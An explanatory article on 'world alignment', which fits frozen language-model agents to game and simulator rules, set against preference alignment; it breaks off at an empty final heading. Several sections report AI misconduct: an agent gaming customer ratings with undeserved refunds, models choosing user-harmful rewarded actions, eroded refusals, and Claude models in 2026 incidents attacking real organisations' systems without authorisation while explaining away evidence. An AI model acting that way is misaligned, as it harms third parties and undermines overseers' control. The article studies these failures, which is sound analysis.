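# World alignment: fitting a pretrained language model agent to its environment without fine-tuning

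## What it means to fit a model to its environment

World alignment means making a language model's predictions match the rules of a particular environment, such as a game, a website or a household simulator. The model acts there as an agent, choosing actions and receiving their results. Pretraining on text gives it broad expectations about how worlds usually work, which researchers call its *prior*, but not the exact rules of that environment. World alignment supplies corrections while the model stays *frozen*, with its weights unchanged. These corrections come from interaction with the environment and are given to the model as text, graphs or code.

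The standard example comes from Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and craft them into better tools. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *WALL-E*, describe an agent on its way to a diamond. It plans to mine with a stone pickaxe, and a language model, asked for the outcome in advance, predicts success. In the game the action fails. A language model then looks over the agent's experience and draws out a general rule: if the tool does not suit the material, mining fails. With that rule in force the prediction for the stone pickaxe changes to failure, and the agent plans again with an iron one. (The paper's illustration puts the failure at iron ore. Zhou and colleagues, in later conference slides, speak of a diamond, which fits the ordinary game better, since a stone pickaxe does break iron ore there.)

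The rule is a short program that takes the current situation and the proposed action, identifies the tool and the material, and asks a language model whether it is true or false that the tool is appropriate for mining that material in Minecraft. If the answer is false, the program returns a failure and a suggestion to use a proper tool. The model could apparently state the fact about pickaxes when asked directly, but left it out when predicting what the action would do, so much of what the rule adds is the instruction to check whether the tool is appropriate.

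### States, actions and what the agent sees

The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. For the Minecraft agent, it includes the inventory, equipment, health and light level. An *action* is a command, such as mining or crafting something. A *transition*, written (s, a, s′), consists of a state, the action taken in it, and the state that followed. A *trajectory* is the sequence of transitions from one episode, a single attempt at a task.

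The *environment dynamics* are the rules that determine which state comes next. They are usually written as a transition function, T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s. Often one outcome has probability 1, but an action can also have several possible outcomes. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses a small puzzle game in which a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. T(chest open | chest locked, use key) is therefore 0.8, and the chest stays locked with probability 0.2, so one failed attempt is only weak evidence that the key doesn't work.

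An agent rarely sees the whole state. It receives an *observation*, which may leave a lot out. For example, in *ALFWorld*, a paper about a text simulator of homes, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) print the game engine's internal record of a situation in which the player is at the microwave, the microwave is closed, and a mug is inside. The agent reads only that the microwave is closed. The dynamics are simple, since opening the microwave changes it from closed to open. Yet the agent cannot predict with confidence what it will read after opening the door, because that depends on what is inside, which it has not seen.

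Such a setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. To predict the next observation, however, the agent may need everything it has seen and done so far. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls this record the history. It matters even when the agent can see the full state, because past transitions help to identify which rules apply.

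In ALFWorld, the agent types commands such as "go to", "take", "open", "heat" and "cool". The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. Shridhar and colleagues supply 3,553 training tasks, and the usual test set has 134 tasks in rooms that do not occur in training. When an action fails, the game prints only "Nothing happens", which doesn't tell the agent what went wrong. Shridhar and colleagues found that an agent which always picks its top-ranked command tends to repeat the same mistake after this message.

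### Choosing an action and predicting its result

The *policy* chooses an action, and the *world model* predicts the action's outcome. Zhu describes both as conditional prediction. A policy predicts an action given the history and the task, while a world model predicts the next observation given the history and an action. One language model can do both jobs, sometimes with only a change of prompt. It can be asked what to do next, or what would happen if the agent took a certain action.

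In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of text-based world models, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress that the second kind of answer is counterfactual. It describes how the situation would change if the agent took the action, so it can turn out false. In WALL-E, one call to a language model proposes actions, and a separate call, together with the learned rules, predicts their outcomes. A single response can also do both. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), an agent describes the current state and predicts the next one in the course of choosing its action.

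Many agents have a policy and no explicit world model. The best known is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which is a baseline in much of the later work. *ReAct* prompted a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, to mix written thoughts with its actions. A thought adds to the text from which the model produces its next action, for instance by breaking the goal into steps or noting which step is done, but it does not change the environment. The model solved 71% of ALFWorld's 134 test tasks with the best of six prompts that included thoughts, and 45% with the best prompt that had only actions. Both results come from 2022 models and are now mainly of historical interest.

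The cause of the improvement is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance on tasks like ALFWorld's to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the test tasks, not to the interleaved thoughts. If that is right, a good ReAct score doesn't establish that the model had the household's dynamics right, because it may have been following the steps in the examples.

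Yao and colleagues also show what a policy error looks like. An agent that acts without writing out its thoughts keeps trying to take a peppershaker from a sink that does not contain one. The log records the repeated bad action but not what the agent expected, because the agent never stated a prediction. If asked, the model might have forecast success, or it might have forecast failure even though the policy produced the command. These two cases call for different repairs, but they would look the same in the log.

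An error in a world model is easier to identify than a bad choice of action. If the model predicted that an action would succeed and it failed, then in a deterministic environment that single transition shows the prediction was wrong, whatever the agent's goal was. Actions are harder to judge because several may be acceptable at the same moment, and a poor one may do no visible harm until the agent runs out of steps. Much of the appeal of working on predictions is that every step the agent takes produces an outcome to check them against. Good predictions do not guarantee good choices, however, since an agent could correctly predict the result of every action it takes and still make no progress toward its goal.

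### Where the prediction and the outcome disagree

World alignment is meant to close the gap between what the frozen model f predicts and what really happens. The gap consists of the recorded transitions (s, a, s′) where the prediction f(s, a) differs from the real next state s′.

In practice the comparison is coarser. In *WALL-E 2.0*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) check only whether the model correctly predicted the action's success or failure. They argue that the other effects mostly follow from this: if crafting a table succeeds, there is one more table and less wood. A full comparison would also pick up noise from things like the weather or passing creatures. However, the simpler check can miss errors about exactly what a successful action does.

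Fit is also harder to judge when outcomes are random. A model that gives the key an 80% chance of working is not wrong just because the key fails once. Judging the model requires comparing its predicted probabilities with T(s′ | s, a), which takes many trials. Zhou and colleagues concede that the rules in the first WALL-E cannot express such randomness. In Minecraft, gathering resources at night often fails because of hostile creatures but sometimes works, yet their system learned a rule that gathering always fails when the light is below its maximum.

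A wrong prediction can come from a missing fact. *EvoBelief* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, in which an agent has to put a cool mug in a cabinet. The agent is holding the mug at a countertop, across the kitchen from the fridge. The system had earlier formed a rule while cooling bread, and confirmed it on lettuce, that cooling works only if the agent is holding the object and standing at the open fridge. The rule changes the prediction, so the agent walks to the fridge first. The rule is consistent with common sense, but a pretrained model can't know in advance whether this simulator requires that step or lets the agent cool the mug from across the kitchen.

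Other facts contradict the prior, and these are harder to absorb. In the puzzle game with the chest, some worlds have a changed rule: the key never works, and the tool lying next to it, say a hammer, does. Every failure gives the same message, "nothing". How long should an agent go on with the key? Let ν be the probability it gives at the start to the rule having changed. A changed rule makes failure certain, while under the normal rule each failure has probability 0.2, so after k failures in a row the probability of a change is

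ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k).

If that probability is p, the hammer works with probability p and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − p), so the hammer becomes the better choice once p passes about 0.44. Starting from ν = 10%, one failure raises p to about 36% and two raise it to about 74%, so the ideal agent tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer. Starting from ν = 0.1%, it switches after five failures. An agent that updates correctly can therefore recover from a strong prior, but whether a language model updates even roughly this way is an empirical question.

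The remaining source of error is hidden state, which can cause mistakes even when the model has every rule right. The mug in the closed microwave is one case. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another, from the science simulator ScienceWorld. The agent's instruction concerns a red light bulb that is not in the room, and the agent tries to act on it instead of going to look for it. Another rule about light bulbs would not help, because the agent needs to search and remember what it finds. To help the agent remember, WALL-E 2.0 keeps a *scene graph*, a running record of which objects the agent has seen and where.

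ALFWorld does not report why an action failed. It returns "Nothing happens" whether the agent is standing in the wrong place, the object is somewhere else, or the command contains a misspelt name. Someone who studies a single failed transition often cannot tell whether the agent lacked a fact about how the environment works or could not see part of its current state. A system that turns every failure into a rule will therefore sometimes record a false rule about fridges when the lettuce was in another room.

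### The origin of the term, and the claim that came with it

Zhou and colleagues, from the University of Technology Sydney, the University of Maryland and Tencent, introduced "world alignment" in this sense in October 2024 with WALL-E, short for "World Alignment by ruLe LEarning". They chose the phrase to compare their problem with the much more studied one of aligning models with human preferences. The second version, WALL-E 2.0, followed in April 2025 and added graphs to the rules. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published it that year without the "2.0" in its title. The abstract of *WALL-E* describes the method as "training-free". Others have since worked on the problem under different names. In *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2026) use "physical hallucinations" for plans that are logically sound but that the agent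 cannot carry out. They also correct these without changing the model's weights.

The 2024 paper made the strong claim that, given how much a language model already knows, "only a few additional rules suffice" to align its predictions with an environment. The 2025 version similarly states that language models already cover the most common knowledge of dynamics. This position combines two claims, that the prior gets most transitions right and that the remaining errors follow a pattern, so a short list of rules can correct them. Either claim could be false while the other is true. For example, a model might be wrong about only 5% of transitions, but if each error had a different cause, no short list of rules could correct them all.

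After pruning, the system kept six rules for Minecraft and eleven for ALFWorld. In the paper's Minecraft experiments, the agent completed 37% of tasks on average with no world model, 38% when it used the uncorrected language model to predict outcomes, and 69% when the learned rules were added to the world model.

But these environments are easy tests of the idea, because Minecraft is a very popular game and ALFWorld's kitchens follow common sense. Yao and colleagues remarked that finding household objects in their likely places suits a pretrained model well, and *EvoBelief* classes ALFWorld as largely aligned with the prior from the start. The first half of the claim looks weaker in other environments. *From Word to World* (2025) tested how well language models predict the next state in several text environments. With a few examples in the prompt, pretrained models showed real ability, but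 their accuracy on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, levelled off in the mid-50s per cent. Models fine-tuned on recorded transitions reached 99% on ALFWorld, so even there the best predictions came from fine-tuning.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) sets a harder task, in which a language model must propose a model of the whole environment. Agents that relied on a single first proposal won 8% of episodes in an environment named Lava and 49% in one named Block. After the system refined the proposals against data, agents won 83% and 60%. The prior's usefulness evidently varies a lot between environments, even within one study.

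The hardest test in the WALL-E papers is Mars, a family of Minecraft-like worlds whose designers altered the terrain, the survival rules or the dependencies between tasks. In some of these worlds, for example, cows shoot arrows. Zhou and colleagues report an average reward, which mostly counts achievements unlocked, of 9.5 in the unmodified world. The reward rose to 13.8 when only the survival rules changed, so contradicting the model's prior does not always hurt. It fell to 1.3 when all three kinds of change were combined, which was poor but still the best result among the language-model agents they compared. They suspect that their method's rules, which suit specific mechanics, cannot fully capture more general and complex ones.

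## How this differs from aligning a model with human preferences

Aligning a language model usually means training it to give responses that people approve of, which is called *preference alignment*. World alignment concerns the model's predictions about its environment. A model can do well at one and badly at the other.

Zhou and colleagues' formal description of an agent's problem separates what counts as a good outcome from how the world works. The reward function r scores an action taken in a state, while the transition function T describes how actions change the state. Either function can change without the other.

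### The two objectives

The best-known method of preference alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps. Developers train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. The objective in this last step is to choose the policy π that maximises

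E[ r(x, y) − β × KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ].

In this objective, x is a prompt from a training set and y is the model's response. The policy π is the language model being trained, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The reference model, π_ref, is usually the same language model before this training step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy differs from the reference model. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. β sets how heavily the objective penalises that difference.

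The penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximises only the learned reward may exploit them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the exact form of the best policy, in which each response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward model scores one of them a point higher. The best policy gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1, even if the extra point was a mistake.

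T does not appear in this objective. Lambert notes that standard RLHF has no state transitions, because each prompt comes from a dataset and the model's response does not determine the next one. A model could therefore score very highly without learning anything about what its actions do in Minecraft.

In world alignment, the model f stays fixed and the aim is to choose external knowledge K that minimises

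E[ d(f(s, a; K), s′) ].

Here f(s, a; K) is the model's prediction given K, and d measures the distance between that prediction and the real outcome s′. With WALL-E 2.0's success-or-failure check, d is in effect 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so the average is the error rate. The average covers only transitions the agent has met, so a false rule about an untried action does not raise it.

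Ren and colleagues combine two objectives by having the agent maximise its chance of completing the task, subject to the smallest possible divergence between predicted and actual states. Only minimising the divergence is world alignment in the narrow sense. The goal comes from the task, and in their experiments a script in the simulator checks whether the agent has reached it.

| | World alignment | Preference alignment |
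|---|---|---|
| What has to match | Predicted and real outcomes of actions | The model's responses and what people approve of |
| Source of the error signal | Transitions recorded in the environment | People's judgements, usually through a reward model |
| What changes | Knowledge given to a frozen model | The model's weights |
| Who can say the result is wrong | Anyone who can try the action and see | The people whose preferences are at stake |

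The row on what changes describes common practice, but developers can also fine-tune a model on an environment's transitions or put instructions about conduct in a prompt. The difference in the last row is deeper. One failed attempt can refute a rule about pickaxes no matter how many people like the rule, but when people dislike a response, there may be no further fact to check their judgement against. People can also disagree with each other, so reducing their judgements to one score in a reward model requires some way of resolving the disagreement.

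### Aims and beliefs

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle complaints and gives it a command that pays refunds. In the best case, the agent's goal is to settle complaints fairly and it correctly predicts that the command pays out immediately, so it checks the order before running it.

Now suppose the agent's aim is still good, but it believes that the command only files a request for staff to review. It uses the command on a doubtful claim, and the command pays the claim. World alignment is meant to correct this kind of mistake, because the payment contradicts the agent's prediction and the agent can record a rule for next time.

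An agent can also predict its environment correctly and still pursue the wrong goal. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that kept a memory of its interactions. The agent's behavior was stable until about round 60, when it abruptly got worse. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to use refunds to get high ratings. Shao and colleagues call this a flawed heuristic, but it is probably correct as a prediction about customers. The agent went wrong by pursuing ratings at the shop's expense, and more accurate data on how customers respond to refunds would not have fixed that.

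Finally, suppose the agent wants high ratings no matter what the shop loses, but wrongly believes that long apologies earn them. It writes long apologies, and the shop loses very little. Correcting that belief through world alignment makes the outcome worse, because the agent then starts handing out refunds.

The reason is general. An agent that plans with predictions chooses the action a with the highest value of

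Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) × U(s′),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes, T̂ is the agent's estimate of their probabilities and U is how much it values each one. World alignment brings T̂ closer to T and does nothing to U. If U were reversed, so that the agent sought everything it now avoids, the same T̂ would be just as useful to it. For an ideal planner, replacing a wrong T̂ with the true T can only raise the expected U or leave it unchanged. Whether anyone else benefits depends on what U is.

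Accurate prediction still matters for safety. Zhou and colleagues argue that agents create safety risks when they act in real environments without first checking their actions in a world model. This is surely right for an agent with good aims, which would avoid many accidents if it could foresee them. But Ren and colleagues warn against treating their own system, WorldMind, as a standalone safety layer, and the warning applies to world alignment in general.

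The separation is also cleaner in the formulas than in a prompt, because text that a frozen model reads can change its conduct as well as its predictions. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent solve ordinary programming problems for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its prompt and its weights unchanged, the agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as references and decide for itself raised the rate only to 66.9%. These were strategies for solving problems rather than rules about an environment, so the result may not fully apply to something like WALL-E's short list of rules. Still, it is a reason to retest an agent's conduct after adding knowledge meant only to improve its predictions.

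### When the user is part of the environment

The distinction is harder to draw when the agent has to predict a person. In their survey, Li and colleagues name two things an agent may need to model, the external environment and the human user. A model of the user predicts their preferences, intentions and progress on the task. For an agent that books travel, "this customer wants the cheapest flight" is then a claim about the environment that the customer's next reply can disprove.

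Predicting what a user wants is world modelling, whereas preference alignment concerns whether an agent is disposed to satisfy those wants. A swindler, for example, needs to know very well what the victim wants and swindles better by learning more, but isn't disposed to satisfy those wants. To separate the two in an agent, one would hold its predictions about the user fixed and observe how it uses them.

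RLHF also separates prediction from action. The reward model predicts which response people will prefer, and its developers can check it against held-out judgements. The language model acts on those predictions only after a later step adjusts its policy.

Users may also reward actions that are bad for them. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose the action that had worked best in the past, even though it undermined the interests of users or others affected by the outcome. The models never chose that action without the histories. In one medical case, the agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The agent seems to have mispredicted the user's reaction as well as pursued the wrong goal, since a person with a gunshot wound is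 unlikely to be satisfied with breathing exercises. Better prediction might have fixed this case, but it would not help where users really are pleased by something that harms them.

### The simulation incidents of 2026

Incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models show how hard it can be to tell whether a model's false beliefs or its conduct is at fault. During cybersecurity exercises, the models' prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they acted against real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on July 30, 2026, and found a fourth in August.

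Anthropic's first report treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It found instead that the models' reasoning was biased, in that they read evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were reckless, in that they were willing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

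The models held the false belief because their operators had told them something untrue. In the most serious incident, though, Claude Mythos 5 clearly identified later evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but rarely did so during its task.

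To test whether Mythos 5 acted as it did because it falsely believed the system wasn't real, Anthropic replayed the incident from just before the model committed to a harmful plan and changed the evidence it saw. Signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the false belief had been the whole problem, that share should have dropped too. The model abandoned that route every time only when it was told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

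The conduct was also wrong by the model's own estimates. When Anthropic asked for the probability that the target was real, Mythos 5's estimate in one replay was 5%, which it lowered to 1–2% when asked why it was going ahead. Even a 5% chance of harming a real organisation is far too great a risk to take to solve an exercise.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It usually said, correctly, that its target was a real company, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise. In replays it acted against the target 69% of the time, and further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, mostly cases of only reading data, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. So the model was wrong about having permission, and it almost never checked. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it, the model admitted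 every time that nobody had.

World alignment as described so far would have missed that error. A command usually works the same way whether or not the owner has allowed it, so a system that compares predicted with actual success would have found nothing to correct. Transitions may never show whether an action is permitted, even though permission is a fact about the agent's situation.

An unreleased research model comes closest to a case of false belief. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that the internet was a replica, and stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. In replays from that moment, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic added a statement to the model's reasoning that the company was real, it always stopped. So the model's conduct did depend on its belief, though it had formed that belief by giving too little weight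 to contrary evidence.

The desire to finish a task can apparently distort what a model concludes about its surroundings, so aims and beliefs are not as independent as the shop example suggests. One result supports this. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more tasks that rewarded appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task was impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model. Training aimed at conduct had improved how the model handled evidence. (Anthropic's own researchers disagreed at times about what it means for a model to hold a belief, which is a good reason to give more weight to the replays than to the models' statements.)

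### Whether to call both "alignment"

There is a reasonable case for calling both "alignment", since both start with a capable pretrained model and try to correct its departures from an external standard without losing what it already knows. RLHF protects that knowledge by penalizing divergence from the reference model, and world alignment protects it by keeping the weights frozen. Failures of either kind can also harm users in the same way, such as by losing them money through a mistaken refund.

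The case against the term is stronger. In AI safety, "aligned" normally implies that a system has acceptable aims, but the world alignment objective doesn't refer to aims. A reader could easily take "an aligned world model" to mean a safe one. "Misalignment" is worse, because it has no qualifier. Ren and colleagues use it for the "misalignment between semantic planning and environmental reality", such as an agent trying to slice something without holding a knife. Anthropic uses it for models that explained away evidence and took harmful actions against real systems. A rule requiring a knife would fix the slicing problem, but in Anthropic's case, Mythos 5 often carried on even after better evidence had changed what it said.

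## Deciding whether to train the model or leave it frozen

A developer can make an agent's predictions better match its environment by training the model, or by leaving it frozen and supplying what it lacks. Supervised training trains the model to reproduce the outcomes in recorded transitions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that earn a reward, either for predicting well or for completing the task. With a frozen model, the developer can put knowledge in the context, the text the model reads before it answers, or use a program to enforce the rules, for instance by blocking any action that breaks one.

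Trained models have the best prediction scores so far, but training requires access to the weights, a lot of data and an environment that doesn't change much. Leaving the model frozen requires less, but it depends on the model using the information in its context, which recent experiments show models often fail to do.

### Learning from recorded transitions

Supervised training minimises the next-state loss, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, write as

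L(φ) = −E[ log p_φ(s′ | s, a) ].

Here φ is the model's weights, and E is the average over recorded transitions. The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the real next observation a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. Training changes φ to reduce the gap between the model's predictions and the environment, while world alignment tries to reduce it by changing the external knowledge K.

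*From Word to World* measured how much data this takes by training small open models on GPT-4o's trajectories in several text environments, including the failures. After training, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters correctly predicted 99.9% of next observations in ALFWorld and 98.6% in ScienceWorld, compared with 77% and 73% for the best frozen model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples in its prompt. Training also raised the best score from 49% to 71% in TextWorld, a collection of text adventures, and from 66% to 79% in WebShop. In StableToolBench, where the model must produce software tools' replies, every frozen model scored zero and the trained one scored 49%.

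The gains levelled off at about 20,000 trajectories in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld. They were still growing at 70,000 trajectories in WebShop and at 160,000 single exchanges in StableToolBench. The real web may require far more data. Li and colleagues mention one model trained on 1.06 million web trajectories.

These scores probably exaggerate how much training teaches a model about dynamics. They count only exact matches, so a frozen model that predicts the right outcome in its own words gets no credit, while a trained model has learned the environment's phrasing. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the world model also received a full description of the starting state, which a working agent would not have. The 99% score therefore shows that the model learned the rules, but not that it could predict what an agent will find in a closed drawer.

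How well a trained world model works also depends on which agents produced its training data. In one test, agents acted inside the world model, and the same actions were replayed in the real ScienceWorld. The replay's success rate was then divided by the agent's ordinary success rate. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent than GPT-4o, this ratio was 0.49 when the training data came from GPT-4o alone and 0.81 when the same amount of data came from four different agents. GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeded in either case, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the direction makes sense because a weak agent tries odd actions whose results rarely appear in a strong agent's trajectories.

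### Rewarding a prediction for its meaning

The next-state loss treats wording as part of the answer. A model that predicts "the fridge is open and empty" incurs a loss if the game prints "You open the fridge. There is nothing inside." *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) replaces this loss with a reward for getting the meaning right. The method, RWML, uses a separate embedding model E, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between the predicted state ŝ and the real state s′ is

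d(ŝ, s′) = 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s′)),

where cos measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The reward is 1 if d falls below a threshold and 0 otherwise.

Training starts with the model acting in the environment and recording its own transitions. For each one, it reasons about the action and writes several predictions of the outcome. The training algorithm, GRPO, scores every prediction against the others in its group:

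A = (r − mean(r)) / std(r).

If one prediction out of four earns the reward, its advantage A is about 1.7, and the other three get about −0.6. GRPO makes the rewarded prediction more likely and the others less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the advantages are zero and that transition provides no training signal. RWML therefore discards most of the transitions that are too easy.

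The same model later acts as the agent, so the experiment shows whether learning to predict helps it choose. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B for ALFWorld and Qwen3-8B for τ²-Bench, in which an agent handles customer service with software tools and a simulated customer. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Next-state loss only | 2.8 | 27.9 |
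| RWML only | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward only | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Next-state loss, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

The second row suggests that a model can predict an environment well and still be a very poor agent in it. Training on the next-state loss alone made the agent worse at acting, even though it used the same data as RWML. It also damaged unrelated abilities. After training on ALFWorld, the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77% to 67%, whereas RWML lowered it only to 75%.

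RWML's own gain seems to come from learning the dynamics. Rewarding only correct formatting raised ALFWorld success by just two points, to 15.1%. On τ²-Bench, RWML did as well as training on task success, without using any information about which attempts had succeeded. On ALFWorld, though, most of the improvement came from the task reward.

The method is also sensitive to the choice of filter and reward. About 43% of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's actions in ALFWorld were invalid, and without the filter for easy transitions, these dominated the training and success fell to 2.9%. Replacing the embedding model with a language model as judge also gave worse results, partly because the judge sometimes rewarded answers that gamed it. Measuring similarity of meaning can miss important errors too. Li and colleagues point out that a predicted shopping page can closely resemble the real one but omit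 the product the agent needs. They describe another method, BehR, that instead rewards a prediction for leading a reference agent to the same next action as the real observation would.

### Prediction as a side task

RWML trains prediction first and action second. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, train both at once. While the agent practises tasks for reward, it also learns from two extra questions about each transition: what followed the action, and which action led from the first state to the second. The total loss is

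L = L_RL + λ(t) × ( −E[log p(s′ | s, a)] − E[log p(a | s, s′)] ).

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The weight λ(t) starts at 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the model's size, and falls to zero along a cosine curve, so the agent trains only on the task toward the end.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and GRPO, the success rate rose from 72.8% to 77.4% on ALFWorld and by about ten points, to 67.0%, on WebShop. The WebShop gain is convincing, but the ALFWorld gain is about as large as the variation between the three training runs. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains shrank to about 3 points in each environment, perhaps because a larger model starts with a better prior.

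The side tasks add little training time because they reuse transitions the agent already produces. They added 1.6 seconds to a training step that included 154.6 seconds of acting in the environment. On average, the agent needed 68.5% as many training steps to reach plain reinforcement learning's final score. But too much weight on prediction cancels the benefit. When λ started at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the small model's score on ALFWorld fell back to 72.3%. This fits RWML's comparison, where the next-state loss gave bad results. The loss helps as a small, fading addition to a task reward but does harm when the model trains on it alone.

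### Trained and frozen agents compared

Liu and colleagues keep the world model separate from the agent and train the agent to use it. They first fine-tune an agent on expert demonstrations, let it act, and train a world model on the transitions from both the demonstrations and the agent's own actions. At each step the agent can simulate K steps ahead, with the policy proposing actions and the world model predicting their results.

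The agent has to learn how large K should be, and the demonstrations don't include that. Liu and colleagues therefore try each value on the expert's trajectories and pick the one that maximises

log p(a* | s, imagined future of k steps) − λ_K × k,

where a* is the expert's action and λ_K is a charge for each imagined step. They train the agent to imitate both the action and the chosen K, and then improve it with reinforcement learning, using a reward that also subtracts the cost of looking ahead.

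With Qwen3-8B as the backbone, this agent completed 88.6% of ALFWorld tasks. A version that Liu and colleagues call training-free, with a frozen policy, completed 41.4%, and ReAct prompting 19.3%. That looks like a decisive win for training, but plain imitation of the expert, with no world model at all, already reached 70.7%. Much of the difference therefore comes from having expert demonstrations. (The "training-free" agent apparently still consulted the trained world model, so it isn't a pure example of the frozen route either.)

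Comparisons with larger frozen models are even harder to interpret. In the RWML experiments, GPT-5 with ReAct prompting completed 49% of ALFWorld tasks, while the trained 7-billion-parameter model completed 88%. *From Word to World* reports that GPT-5 completed 91% in the same environment. The set-ups differ, and RWML's limit of 30 steps per task may explain part of the gap between the two GPT-5 results, but that 42-point gap is larger than most of the gains from training. On τ²-Bench, GPT-5 scored 59% and the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 44%. The large frozen models in these comparisons also had no learned rules.

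### When reinforcement learning misses the answer

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* isolates a more basic limit of training on task success, using the puzzle game where the hammer sometimes replaces the key. If 5% of worlds have the changed rule, an ideal agent would put the probability of a change at 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice, so it should switch to the hammer after the second failure.

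The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player that updated its beliefs correctly but hedged by choosing the hammer with exactly the probability that the rule had changed. The models copied it closely, assigning the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. So a network with fixed weights can weigh evidence in its context almost perfectly, at least when it was trained on examples of exactly that. Reinforcement learning then made the models more decisive, lowering the hammer's probability to 10% after one failure, when switching is premature, and raising it to 77% after two.

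Reinforcement learning taught the models to switch from the key to the hammer only if they already tried the hammer often enough. When they switched in about 1 in 23 of their decisions after two failures in the training games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When they switched in 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning even reduced the hammer's remaining probability by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

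Whether a training run learns the switch depends on how many groups of attempts include at least one that switches and wins. If an attempt does so with probability q when the rule has changed, a group of N attempts contains a winner with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Suppose q is 1% and the rule has changed in 5% of problems. A run of 102,400 attempts in groups of 4 has about 1,280 groups with a changed rule, and about 50 of them contain a winner. In groups of 256, the same number of attempts gives only about 20 groups with a changed rule, of which about 18 contain a winner. In the experiments, a run with about 35 winning groups had an even chance of learning the switch. Nine of 10 runs learned it with groups of 4, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

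More practice can therefore make a failed run succeed. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before. The threshold of 35 comes from a toy world with models of at most 85 million parameters, so there is no reason to expect the same number for a web agent. But any agent trained with GRPO can have the same problem, because GRPO cannot reward something the agent never does. A developer who already knows about the hammer can skip the search by writing the rule into the agent's context.

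### Whether a frozen model uses what it reads

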